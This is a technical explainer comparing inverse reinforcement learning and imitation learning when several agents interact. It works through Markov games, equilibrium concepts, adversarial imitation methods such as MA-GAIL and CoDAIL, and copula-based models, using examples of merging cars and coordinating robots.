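# Inverse reinforcement learning versus imitation learning in multi-agent settings

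## What is the difference between copying agents and inferring what they want?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a learner works out how to act from recordings of others acting, without receiving a score for its own actions. The most direct methods copy, searching for a rule that produces the recorded actions in the recorded situations. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that would make the recorded behaviour a sensible choice. A planner can then compute new behaviour from that reward. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Researchers developed both copying and IRL for a single demonstrator, and both get considerably harder when the recordings show several agents who react to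 one another.

For example, Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, used 87 recordings of cars merging onto a motorway at one on-ramp in China, each between five and nine seconds long. Every recording has a merging car and, behind it on the main lane, a driver who may or may not make room.

An imitation learner would split these recordings into pairs of situation and action, such as the cars' distance and speeds at one moment and how hard the merging driver then accelerated. It would fit one function to the merging drivers' pairs and another to the followers', but neither function would represent why a follower braked. Mehr and colleagues instead assumed that each driver trades off progress, comfort and safety, and they used the recordings to estimate how heavily each driver weighs nine measurable features, including hard acceleration and closeness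 to other cars. From those weights they computed how two such drivers would behave towards each other.

The copied functions are ready to use, but only in situations like the recorded ones. The weights can't be used for driving until someone does the further computation, but repeating that computation lets the same weights be used for a longer ramp or a faster road. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives this reuse in new environments as a main attraction of IRL, along with the insight that a reward gives into the agents' intentions.

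Mehr and colleagues tested their method against a reward-inferring method that treats the other car as a moving obstacle, but not against one that copies drivers' behaviour. Their method predicted the cars' positions over five seconds clearly better than the obstacle method, and about as well as a hand-designed car-following model tuned to the same data. It did worse on the average distance between the merging car and the follower, giving 8.7 metres when the true figure was 7.4 and the obstacle method gave 7.0. Modelling the interaction therefore helped, though not on every measure, and 87 merges at one ramp is a small sample.

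### The Markov game

Most work on both approaches models the agents' interaction as a Markov game. In each state $s$, all $N$ agents act at the same time, and agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$. The state and the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ determine the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of each next state $s'$. Agent $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,a)$ that may depend on every agent's action. With one agent, a Markov game is the Markov decision process used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

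A policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes each action in each state. A joint policy $\pi$ does so for all the agents together, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$. Agent $i$'s return is the total reward that it can expect:

$$J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Some papers drop the discount and stop after a fixed number of steps $H$, the horizon.) The demonstrators follow a joint policy $\pi_E$, with E for "expert", the usual word in the literature, although nothing guarantees that they are any good. The learner receives a set $D$ of the states they passed through and the actions they took there. It never sees the rewards.

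One more quantity does a great deal of work in what follows. The occupancy measure records how often a joint policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted like later rewards:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

(Some papers multiply $\rho$ by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to one.) The second equation means that if a learner's occupancy measure equals the demonstrators', every agent gets the same return as under the demonstrators' policies, whatever the rewards are, so the learner can match those returns without anyone knowing the rewards.

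One can also recover the policy from the occupancy measure by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$. At a state the demonstrators never visit, this is zero divided by zero. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) accordingly prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that equal occupancy measures imply equal policies only on the visited states. A single learner that matches the demonstrators perfectly never reaches an unvisited state, but when there are several agents, a change in another agent's behaviour can lead it to one.

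### What counts as rational play

IRL needs a notion of what a rational agent would do. A single rational agent maximises its return. In a game, the best an agent can do depends on the others, so the basic notion is the best response, a policy that maximises the agent's return $J_i$ while the other agents' policies $\pi_{-i}$ stay fixed. If the agents choose independently and each one's policy is a best response to the rest, the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, and no agent gains by changing only its own policy.

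Early traffic models, as Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, describes them, treat a merge as a game in which one driver merges or waits and the other gives way or does not. Here is such a game with made-up rewards, the merging driver's first:

| | Follower gives way | Follower holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merging driver merges | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
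| Merging driver waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Merging is the best response to a follower who gives way, and giving way is the best response to a car that merges, so that pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Waiting while the follower holds speed is another. In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise, but each then has an expected reward of only about 0.15, and they crash about once in 42 meetings. The rewards do not determine which equilibrium the drivers of a given town will play. If a merging driver from a town that plays the first equilibrium meets a follower from a town that plays the second, they crash because each does what works in their own town.

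A correlated equilibrium lets agents coordinate. Suppose a signal at the ramp shows the two drivers either "merge" and "give way" or "wait" and "hold speed", with equal probability. Neither driver gains by disobeying, because each can tell from its own instruction what the other will do, and each earns 1.5 on average. Two drivers who randomise independently cannot reproduce this pattern, since they would sometimes crash. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents act independently.

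Real drivers make mistakes, but exact equilibrium assumes they don't. Quantal response allows for mistakes by having an agent take each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda\times\text{expected return})$. At $\lambda=0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches a best response. If $\lambda=1$ and the follower is certain to give way, the merging driver in the table merges 88% of the time.

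Song fitted drivers' rewards under this model to recordings from German motorways to predict cut-ins, which are lane changes into a tight gap. At best, 51.0% of the predicted cut-ins happened. The figure was 4.4% for an earlier model that used the same equilibrium concept but took its rewards from physical formulas instead of data. That model was designed for lane changes in general, though, so the comparison probably favors the newer one.

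### Learning from a single demonstrator

The multi-agent methods all grow out of single-agent ones. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning and picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The long-standing objection to cloning is that its errors compound. One wrong action can take the learner to a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to err again. In the classic analysis, if the learner errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps and each step adds at most 1 to the loss, the total loss over $H$ steps can grow like $\epsilon H^2$.

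Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic. They studied cloning with the logarithmic objective above, for a demonstrator who never randomises and a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies that contains the demonstrator's own. With $n$ recorded runs, the loss is at most of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$, where $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a run. If the same parameters are used at every time step, the horizon enters only through $R$, so the loss grows at most linearly with the number of steps. For demonstrators who randomise, quadratic growth is unavoidable without further conditions, which matters for games because an equilibrium may require randomising.

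IRL has a different problem, which is that the question has too many answers. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it explains every recording. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming that demonstrators choose whole paths at random, but with better paths exponentially more likely. If a path $\zeta$ has features $f_\zeta$ (miles of motorway, number of left turns) and the reward is a weighted sum of them, then

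$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The learner picks the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded paths most likely. The gradient is simply the average features of the recorded paths minus those that the model expects, so learning stops when the two agree. Among all the path distributions with the right feature averages, this one has the greatest entropy, which is to say that it adds no preference that the averages do not call for.

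Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.7% for the best rival reward model and 72.4% for assuming that everyone takes the fastest route.

Later papers use a more general form of the objective, with any reward function and a term $\psi$, the regulariser, that penalises implausible ones:

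$$\max_r\;\; -\psi(r)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\max_\pi\big(\mathcal{H}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the return of $\pi$ under $r$, and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrators do well compared with the best that any policy could do, where policies get some credit for randomness. The inner maximisation is a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and IRL has a reputation for being slow because a straightforward implementation has to solve that problem again for every candidate reward.

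### Why the two approaches are closer than they look

Suppose that a learner infers a reward in this way and then optimises it. What policy does it end up with? Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found an answer in which no reward appears:

$$\mathrm{RL}\big(\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\big)=\arg\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi)-\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

(They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The derivation turns on the fact that returns are linear in the occupancy measure. The reward therefore enters the objective, apart from $\psi$, only multiplied by the difference $\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi$. The problem is also convex in the right way for one to swap the order of the two searches and fix the policy first. The search for a reward then becomes a search for whichever reward exposes that policy's departure from the demonstrators most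 severely, after paying the penalty $\psi$. The resulting severity is $\psi^*$, the convex conjugate of $\psi$:

$$\psi^*(x)=\sup_r\; x^\top r-\psi(r).$$

So inferring a reward and then optimising it is equivalent to matching the demonstrators' occupancy measure, and the regulariser $\psi$ determines how the mismatch is measured. If $\psi$ is constant, some reward can penalise any discrepancy without limit, so the learner has to match exactly. If $\psi$ allows only weighted sums of a few features, the comparison covers only those features, as in the taxi model. Exact matching is undesirable with finite data because it would forbid the learner every action missing from the recordings. Much of what the method seems to reveal about the demonstrators' aims therefore comes from the regulariser, which fills in what the data leave open.

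Somebody who only wants to reproduce behaviour in the same environment can thus skip the reward, and Ho and Ermon built a method that does. Their generative adversarial imitation learning trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrators:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big)-\lambda\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

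where $\lambda$ now sets the weight on entropy. The learner acts for a while in the environment, the discriminator updates on the new data, and the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with $-\log(1-D)$ as its reward; then the cycle repeats. This corresponds to one particular choice of $\psi$. On a simulated humanoid the method equalled the demonstrator at every dataset size, while cloning never got past 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a reaching task cloning needed less data. The adversarial learner also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward.

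Adversarial imitation leaves no usable reward when it succeeds. Yu and colleagues point out that the discriminator outputs one half everywhere once the learner is indistinguishable from the demonstrators. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) covers the method in its section on IRL but adds in a footnote that it does not fully belong there. Bergerault and colleagues give it a separate category by classifying methods by what they fit, which is the policy for cloning, the reward for IRL, and the occupancy measure for adversarial imitation.

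### What changes with several agents

With several agents, inverse reinforcement learning must infer all of their rewards jointly. Mehr and colleagues adjust one driver's reward weights, then recompute how both drivers would behave before adjusting the other's weights, because a more timid follower makes the merging driver bolder.

The existence of many equilibria is a more serious problem, because it means that rewards alone don't determine behaviour. Someone who knew every number in the merging table would still not know whether the drivers merge or wait. Inferring rewards from behaviour also becomes more ambiguous. Recordings in which followers always give way fit the table, but they fit equally well if followers simply enjoy giving way. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had to assume that the inferred rewards have a single equilibrium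 to extend the duality result to Markov games.

Finally, from each agent's point of view the others are part of the environment. If they are all learning at the same time, the environment shifts under each of them, and experience from an hour ago describes partners who have since changed. One can avoid this by holding the others to their recorded movements, but then they no longer react. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) includes a telling example from a forced merge. In the recording, the merging driver went ahead after the other slowed. In a model where each driver best responds to the other's known path, both tried to accommodate each other, and the merging driver yielded. (This was one merge, which the researchers had picked for its complexity.)

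Behaviour cloning avoids most of these problems during training. It does not simulate other agents, so their behaviour does not shift as the policy learns, and it does not need to select an equilibrium because its data come from the one the demonstrators were playing. Its difficulties begin when the learned policy has to act among agents who may do things that are not in the demonstrations.

### Three different jobs for the learner

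How much the difference matters depends on what the learner is for. Learners in papers on multi-agent imitation serve at least three purposes, and the papers often leave the purpose unstated.

One goal of imitation learning is to reproduce the behavior of a whole group. Song and colleagues learn a policy for each demonstrator and run all the policies together. Traffic simulation has the same goal. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) makes the strong simplifying assumptions that all drivers share one reward function and that a driver's reward depends on the state and its own action but never directly on other drivers' actions. Because the learner controls every agent, no outsider can disrupt the group's behavior, so matching the demonstrators' occupancy measure is a reasonable definition of success.

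A learner can also act as a coordinator that advises a group. In an example from *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a navigation app learns from an earlier version of itself to recommend routes privately to each driver. If all the drivers obey, this is single-agent imitation applied to their joint policy. But a driver in a hurry may ignore a long detour, and the coordinator then has to give good advice in situations that obedient drivers never created. Its recommendations should therefore form a correlated equilibrium, or at least give no driver more to gain by deviating than the old app's did.

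The learner may also have to join an existing group as one member, like a self-driving car among human drivers. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied this in a traffic game with ten agents on a grid. Agents that trained only with one another learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and did badly when they met agents from a run with the opposite habit. Cloning the target group's behaviour from a handful of observations was not enough either. Combining the two approaches, by adding a term that favours the observed actions to reinforcement learning, brought the newcomer's rewards close to those of agents that had trained together from the start.

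Their newcomer, however, knew the game's rules and rewards and needed the observations only to tell which equilibrium the group was playing. When the rewards are unknown, the choice between copying and inferring depends on whether the group is playing an equilibrium. If it is, exactly copying the member whom the newcomer replaces is a best response. Otherwise, the best response may be something that no member ever did, which the newcomer couldn't learn by copying.

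## How does adversarial imitation work with several agents?

When a learner controls every member of a group, it succeeds if the group as a whole behaves like the demonstrators. Song and colleagues adapted Ho and Ermon's adversarial method to this task as multi-agent generative adversarial imitation learning (MA-GAIL). Like Ho and Ermon, they started from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and showed that the reward can be eliminated from the problem. But IRL requires a formula for how rational agents behave under given rewards. In a game, that formula must describe an equilibrium, which is harder to write down than the maximum used for a single agent.

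### From equilibrium to an objective

One can state a Nash equilibrium as a constrained optimisation problem. Give each agent a number $v_i(s)$ for every state, meant as the return that it can expect from there on. If the others follow their policies, the value to agent $i$ of taking action $a_i$ now is

$$q_i(s,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\Big[r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s')\Big].$$

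The problem is then

$$\min_{\pi,v}\;\sum_i\sum_s\Big(v_i(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\pi_i}[q_i(s,a_i)]\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(s)\ge q_i(s,a_i)\ \text{for all } i,s,a_i.$$

The constraints make $v_i(s)$ at least as large as the value of any action available to the agent, so no term in the sum can be negative. The total is zero only if each agent's policy achieves the value $v_i(s)$ in every state. When the total is zero, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

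Now let $v$ be the true values of the joint policy $\pi$. The sum is then zero for every joint policy, because the value of a state is the average value of the actions that the policy takes there. Only the constraints can therefore distinguish an equilibrium. They require that no agent gains by departing from its policy for a single step. Song and colleagues prove that one can instead check longer departures, in which an agent acts differently for $t$ steps and then returns to its policy.

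The Lagrangian moves these constraints into the objective by charging a price $\lambda$ for each violation:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\sum_i\sum_{\tau_i}\lambda(\tau_i)\Big(Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i)-v_i(s_0)\Big).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is a possible sequence of states and of agent $i$'s own actions, $Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i)$ is the agent's expected return if it acts out that sequence first, and $v_i(s_0)$ is its return if it never departs. An exact treatment would search over all prices. Song and colleagues choose one convenient set. They take some alternative joint policy $\pi'$ and let $\lambda(\tau_i)$ be the probability of $\tau_i$ when agent $i$ follows $\pi'_i$ and everyone else stays with $\pi$. As $t$ grows, the Lagrangian approaches

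$$\sum_i\Big(J_i(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i})-J_i(\pi)\Big),$$

which adds up what each agent would gain by switching to $\pi'_i$ alone. If one picks the $\pi'$ that makes this total largest, the total is zero exactly when $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium, so the convenient prices lose less than one might fear.

Multi-agent IRL can now look for rewards under which the demonstrators have as little as possible to gain by departing alone:

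$$\arg\max_r\;-\psi(r)+\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_i]-\max_\pi\sum_i\Big(\beta\,\mathcal{H}_i(\pi_i)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_{E,-i}}[r_i]\Big).$$

With one agent and $\beta=1$ this is the single-agent formula. With several, each alternative policy $\pi_i$ competes in a group whose other members still follow the demonstrators' policies. If $\psi$ penalises each agent's reward separately, the problem splits into $N$ ordinary single-agent problems, and Ho and Ermon's duality applies to each. Equilibrium play under the inferred rewards then solves

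$$\min_\pi\;\sum_i\Big(\psi_i^*\big(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_{\pi_i,\pi_{E,-i}}\big)-\beta\,\mathcal{H}_i(\pi_i)\Big).$$

In words, agent $i$ should be able to take one demonstrator's place among the others without changing the occupancy measure.

To get a practical method, Song and colleagues choose the same $\psi$ as in the single-agent case, drop the entropy term, and let the learners practise with one another instead of with the demonstrators. The objective becomes

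$$\min_\pi\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D_i(s,a_i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $D_i$ is agent $i$'s own discriminator.

### The training loop

Song and colleagues first clone the demonstrators, to give the policies a reasonable start. Training then repeats four steps:

1. All the current policies act together in the environment and produce a batch of states and joint actions.
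2. Each discriminator takes a gradient step towards telling agent $i$'s state-action pairs in the batch from a sample of its demonstrator's.
3. The discriminators' outputs supply the rewards, for example $-\log(1-D_i(s,a_i))$, and a value network for each agent updates its prediction of that agent's return.
4. Each policy takes a small step towards the actions that earned more than the prediction.

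The value networks take the other agents' actions as an input, which removes some of the noise that those actions add to an agent's return. The policies don't need this information, so each agent can act on its own observations after training. The training loop requires an environment to practise in, which cloning does not. But in simple simulated games, policies trained this way on 100 to 400 recorded episodes came closer to the demonstrators' rewards than cloned policies did.

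### Where the derivation needs help

The equation for equilibrium play holds only if the inferred rewards lead to a single equilibrium. When there are several, Song and colleagues choose the most random one. This always works for a single agent, because the optimal policies form a convex set, which has exactly one member with the greatest entropy. With several agents, the set of Nash equilibria need not be convex, so more than one equilibrium may have the greatest entropy.

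In the merging game, solving for an equilibrium from the rewards can fail to reproduce the recorded behaviour. Suppose that one recorded driver always merges and the other always gives way, and that IRL returns the rewards in the merging table. Each driver's recorded action is the only best response to the other's, so the right-hand side of the equation correctly gives merging and giving way. But someone who solves the game from the rewards and takes the most random equilibrium gets the one in which both drivers randomise.

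The lack of a unique equilibrium does little harm to training, which never solves for an equilibrium and takes the demonstrators' equilibrium from the data. But it means we can no longer say that MA-GAIL gives the same policies as inferring rewards and then solving the game.

The switch from demonstrators to fellow learners matters more in practice. The derivation requires $\rho_{\pi_i,\pi_{E,-i}}$, the occupancy measure of agent $i$ among the demonstrators. Nobody can measure it during training, because recordings of the demonstrators don't react to agent $i$. Song and colleagues replace it with $\rho_\pi$, the occupancy measure of all the learners together. They justify this by proving that both versions have the same solution, in which each learner acts like its demonstrator. Occupancy measures determine a policy only on visited states, so this result can hold only there. The proof needs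 $\beta=0$, because the entropy of an agent's policy depends on which states the other agents lead it into.

Two problems with the same solution can still give very different guidance along the way. Until training ends, each agent practises among partners who make mistakes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, wrote down the exact correction, which is to weight every sample by

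$$\alpha=\frac{\rho_{\pi_i,\pi_{E,-i}}(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This ratio is hard to estimate and can make learning very noisy, so they set $\alpha=1$, which restores Song and colleagues' substitution. They report that this choice has no significant effect on performance, but their implementation fixes $\alpha$ at 1, so it includes no other setting for comparison.

Traffic simulation provides evidence that the substitution can hurt. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a car controlled by a learned policy drives realistically while another such car nearby hits a third. Human recordings rarely contain such a collision, so a discriminator whose input includes all the nearby cars gives the first car a low score for a collision it was not part of. If the other cars had been driven by demonstrators, as in the derivation, the collision would not have happened.

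The problem grows with traffic density, because the number of pairs of neighbours rises roughly with the square of the number of neighbours. Guo and colleagues gave a standard discriminator each car's 5 nearest neighbours, then 10, then all those within 60 metres. As neighbours were added, its scores for the learned cars fell and became more erratic. They therefore split the discriminator in two. One part compares a car's path with the map, and the other compares the car with one neighbour at a time, giving more weight to close neighbours. Neither part receives information on how the neighbours interact with each other. They also add some of the neighbours' rewards to each car's own, so that no car improves its score by lowering theirs.

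This training raised a cloned policy's realism score from 0.7836 to 0.7889 on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic scenes. The method ranked first on the 2025 leaderboard that Guo and colleagues report, with a score of 0.7864 against the runner-up's 0.7858. Adversarial training therefore improved a strong cloned model only slightly, and its 0.0006 lead on the leaderboard is negligible.

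### What the variants assume about rewards

The regulariser $\psi$ can also express prior knowledge. Song and colleagues give an infinite penalty to any set of rewards that violates their assumptions about the agents, and different assumptions lead to different discriminators.

If all agents share one reward, a single discriminator can score the joint action and give every agent the same reward. This centralised variant is Ho and Ermon's method applied to the joint policy. Guo and colleagues point out its weakness, which is that the agent at fault cannot be identified from a shared score.

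The objective above is the decentralised variant, which has a separate discriminator for each agent. Song and colleagues say it makes no assumption about how the agents' rewards are related, but it does assume that an agent's reward depends only on its own observations and actions. The merging table violates this assumption, because merging is worth 2 or −10 depending on what the follower does at the same time.

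For two agents with opposite rewards, there is a zero-sum variant. If the demonstrators are in equilibrium, then agent 1's return satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1,\pi_{E,2})\;\le\;J_1(\pi_E)\;\le\;J_1(\pi_{E,1},\pi_2).$$

Replacing demonstrator 2 with a learner can only help agent 1, and replacing demonstrator 1 with a learner can only hurt agent 1. The discriminator therefore learns to give high rewards when demonstrator 1 faces learner 2 and low rewards when learner 1 faces demonstrator 2. No recordings of such mixed matches exist, so the method pairs trajectories from the demonstrators with trajectories from the learners.

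In Song and colleagues' tests, the centralised variant did slightly better than the decentralised one on cooperative tasks and often did worse on competitive ones, as expected if the assumptions matter.

### Why no reward is left at the end

For fixed policies, one can work out the best possible discriminator separately for each state and action. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

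$$D_i^*(s,a_i)=\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a_i)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a_i)+\rho_\pi(s,a_i)},\qquad -\log\big(1-D_i^*\big)=\log\Big(1+\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a_i)}{\rho_\pi(s,a_i)}\Big).$$

The learner's reward for an action depends on how often the demonstrators take it relative to how often the learner does. The reward is high for actions the learner takes too rarely and low for actions it takes too often, even if the demonstrators also take them often. Once the frequencies match, the discriminator outputs one half and the reward is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for every visited state-action pair. A constant reward, like a reward of zero, fits any behaviour equally well.

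Yu and colleagues observed this in a game in which three agents have to cover three landmarks. Early in training, the rewards from MA-GAIL's discriminators correlated strongly with the true rewards, but the correlation fell sharply as training went on. Without the true rewards, there is no way to tell when to stop training to keep a useful reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore rejects the discriminator as a source of rewards, and Yu and colleagues' method gives the discriminator a special form from which a reward can be extracted.

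A discriminator output of one half is desirable if the goal is only to imitate, and Guo and colleagues treat it as a sign that training is going well. However, it shows only that the discriminator cannot distinguish the learned behavior from the demonstrations using the inputs it receives.

### The left-right game

Suppose two robots carry a table past a pillar. In the recordings they always go the same way, left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. Each robot chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. A learner fits a separate policy to each robot and matches that robot's frequencies perfectly, so each goes left with probability 0.6.

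| | Demonstrators | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Both go left | 60% | 36% |
| Both go right | 40% | 16% |
| They split up | 0% | 48% |

The first robot's discriminator receives only that robot's actions. These are 60% left and 40% right for both the demonstrators and the learners, so the discriminator can do no better than output one half. The same is true of the second robot's discriminator. Every action earns the same reward, 0.69, so training changes neither policy, and the robots hit the pillar or drop the table almost half the time.

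MA-GAIL's theory does not cover demonstrators whose actions are correlated within a state, because Song and colleagues define a joint policy as a product of independent policies. If demonstrators choose independently in each state, how often each agent takes each action determines how often each combination of actions occurs, so separate discriminators are enough. Demonstrators whose actions are correlated must have had some signal that the recordings leave out.

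A single discriminator can instead evaluate both robots' actions together. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, treats this joint evaluation as the key difference from the single-agent method. In this game, a joint discriminator would detect the problem, since the demonstrators never split up. But separate policies still cannot produce the 60–40 pattern, so training can at best reach the closest distribution they can produce. With an ideal discriminator, adversarial training measures the distance between the demonstrated and learned distributions by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are equal. The divergence is 0.208 for the policies in the table and 0.164 if both robots always go left, which is the lowest value that separate policies can reach. The robots would then never drop the table, but they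 would also never go right. Researchers call this loss of a demonstrated behavior mode collapse.

### Policies that depend on one another

To reproduce the 60–40 pattern, the policies themselves have to be correlated. Liu and colleagues' method, CoDAIL, uses the fact that, under any joint policy, the probability of a joint action equals the probability of the others' actions multiplied by the probability of agent $i$'s action given theirs. Each agent therefore learns a model of how the others act and a policy for choosing its own action given theirs. To act, it samples the others' actions from its model and responds to the sample. Each agent's discriminator receives the state, the agent's own action and the others' actions.

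This does not solve the left-right game. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas*, explain that the agents fail to coordinate because they draw their guesses independently. If each robot guesses "left" 60% of the time and goes the way it guesses, the two still split up 48% of the time.

The discriminator may not detect this either. In Liu and colleagues' update equations, the learners' samples combine an agent's own action with its *guess* of the others' actions. A robot that always follows its guess produces "left, left" 60% of the time and "right, right" 40% of the time, as in the recordings.

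CoDAIL nevertheless did well in games that last up to 50 steps, where agents can observe each other and adjust. In one, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The total rewards of CoDAIL's agents differed from the demonstrators' by 0.27 on average, compared with 1.96 for MA-GAIL. A version with joint discriminators but independent policies had a gap of 1.81, so most of the improvement seems to come from the guesses. However, Liu and colleagues also trained their demonstrators to make such guesses, which may have favoured CoDAIL. On the two cooperative tasks, the differences in reward were small compared with the variation between training runs.

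Wang and colleagues model the dependence directly. A copula is a joint distribution of several numbers, each of which is uniform between 0 and 1 on its own. By a theorem of Sklar, any joint distribution of continuous actions splits into the agents' separate distributions and a copula $c$ that contains all the dependence between them:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid s)=\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\cdot c\big(F_1(a_1\mid s),\dots,F_N(a_N\mid s)\mid s\big),$$

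where $F_i(a_i\mid s)$ is the probability that agent $i$'s action is at most $a_i$. Wang and colleagues first fit the separate policies by maximum likelihood. They then freeze these, convert each recorded action to the number $u_i=F_i(a_i\mid s)$, and fit the copula to the results. To act, the system draws $(u_1,\dots,u_N)$ jointly and converts each number back into an action. In the left-right game, whose actions are discrete, the same idea amounts to drawing one random number for both robots and sending both left if it is below 0.6.

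One of Wang and colleagues' test environments includes the left-right problem. Five particles move under springs, and at every step the simulator picks one of two sets of springs at random, so each particle has two likely movements and all of them switch together. Wang and colleagues scored models by the negative log-likelihood of new recordings, where lower is better. Independent policies scored 8.99, and adding a copula that is the same in every state lowered this to 1.26. For matches between teams of football robots, the same change lowered the score from 3.24 to 0.07. A copula that varied with the state scored 3.12 on the football data, hardly better than independent policies, and Wang and colleagues attributed this to overfitting.

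They also tested whether the copula still works when one agent is replaced, by doubling that agent's actions and generating new data. With the particles, keeping the copula and refitting only the separate policies was almost as good as refitting everything (1.30 against 1.26). With two cars following each other, it was clearly worse (0.45 against −0.95), so the dependence between agents does not always stay the same when one of them is replaced.

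The method is cloning with a better model of the joint action. It has no discriminator and involves no practice in the environment, and it has cloning's difficulties in situations the recordings don't cover. All the agents must also share the random draw. Wang and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same list of random seeds in advance, which would work for a team of robots but not for a robot among people.

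### Coordinating by watching

Agents without a shared signal can still coordinate if they can see what the others do. If the robots choose in turn, the second can follow the first. Wang, Hsieh and Peng (2025), in *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games*, study such leader-follower games, including the exchange of shots in badminton. They argue that CoDAIL loses its correlation here because there is no simultaneous action to guess. Their alternative uses no discriminator and instead models the two players' alternating states as one shared random path, then works out which actions would produce it. The left-right game played in turns doesn't need this method, because once the follower's state includes the leader's move, an ordinary policy can reproduce the recordings, and the follower's own discriminator would detect a move in the wrong direction.

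When no agent has to act first, each can commit to a few steps at a time and keep watching the others. In *MIMIC-D*, Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model for each agent. This network learns to remove noise from recorded action sequences and can then turn pure noise into a new plan. Because different noise leads to different plans, the model can keep both the left and the right option. Each agent observes the others' positions, generates a plan, carries out its first few steps and then generates another.

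They tested this on two agents that have to swap places around an obstacle, with demonstrations spread evenly over six ways of doing it. In 100 trials, their agents collided with each other 12 times, compared with 52 times for diffusion models that did not observe the other agent and 97 times for an adapted MA-GAIL. The MA-GAIL agents also hit the obstacle in 99 trials, so they failed at more than coordination. Ordinary cloning hit the obstacle 98 times, mostly because it averaged the left and right routes into a path straight through the middle.

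Dong and colleagues attribute the coordination partly to joint training, in which they minimise the sum of the agents' losses. But each agent has its own parameters, which affect only its own loss, so minimising the sum is the same as training each agent separately. The "blind" agents also trained on a summed loss and still collided in more than half the trials. The benefit must come from observing the other agent and replanning.

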